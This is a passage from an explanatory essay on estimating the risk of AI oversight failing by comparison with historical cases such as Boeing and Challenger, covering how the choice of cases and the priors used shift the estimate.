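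A difference between AI and the past cases therefore can't show that AI is safe merely by making those cases less relevant. That only moves our estimate back towards what we would believe without them. Some differences are also evidence about AI itself. For example, millions of people can test a released model without the developer's permission, which makes some faults harder to hide. This is a reason to lower the estimated risk of oversight failing, even without considering past cases such as Boeing.

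The choice of cases can distort the answer far more than the weighting does. If a researcher put only the four famous disasters into the same formula and left out the 16 cases in which the safeguards held, the even prior would give (1 + 4) / (2 + 4), or 83 per cent, instead of 23 per cent.

It is reasonable to estimate the risk from AI before there is proper data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger disaster, points out that NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials either, that decisions about risk often depend on rough and disputed expert judgements, and that carrying on as before is also a decision. When the possible harm is very large, even a fairly low probability can justify precautions. One objection is that this reasoning would let a tiny chance of a huge disaster forbid almost anything. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for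 an AI disaster are far from tiny, but those claims are themselves disputed judgements, and the historical cases can't settle who is right about them.
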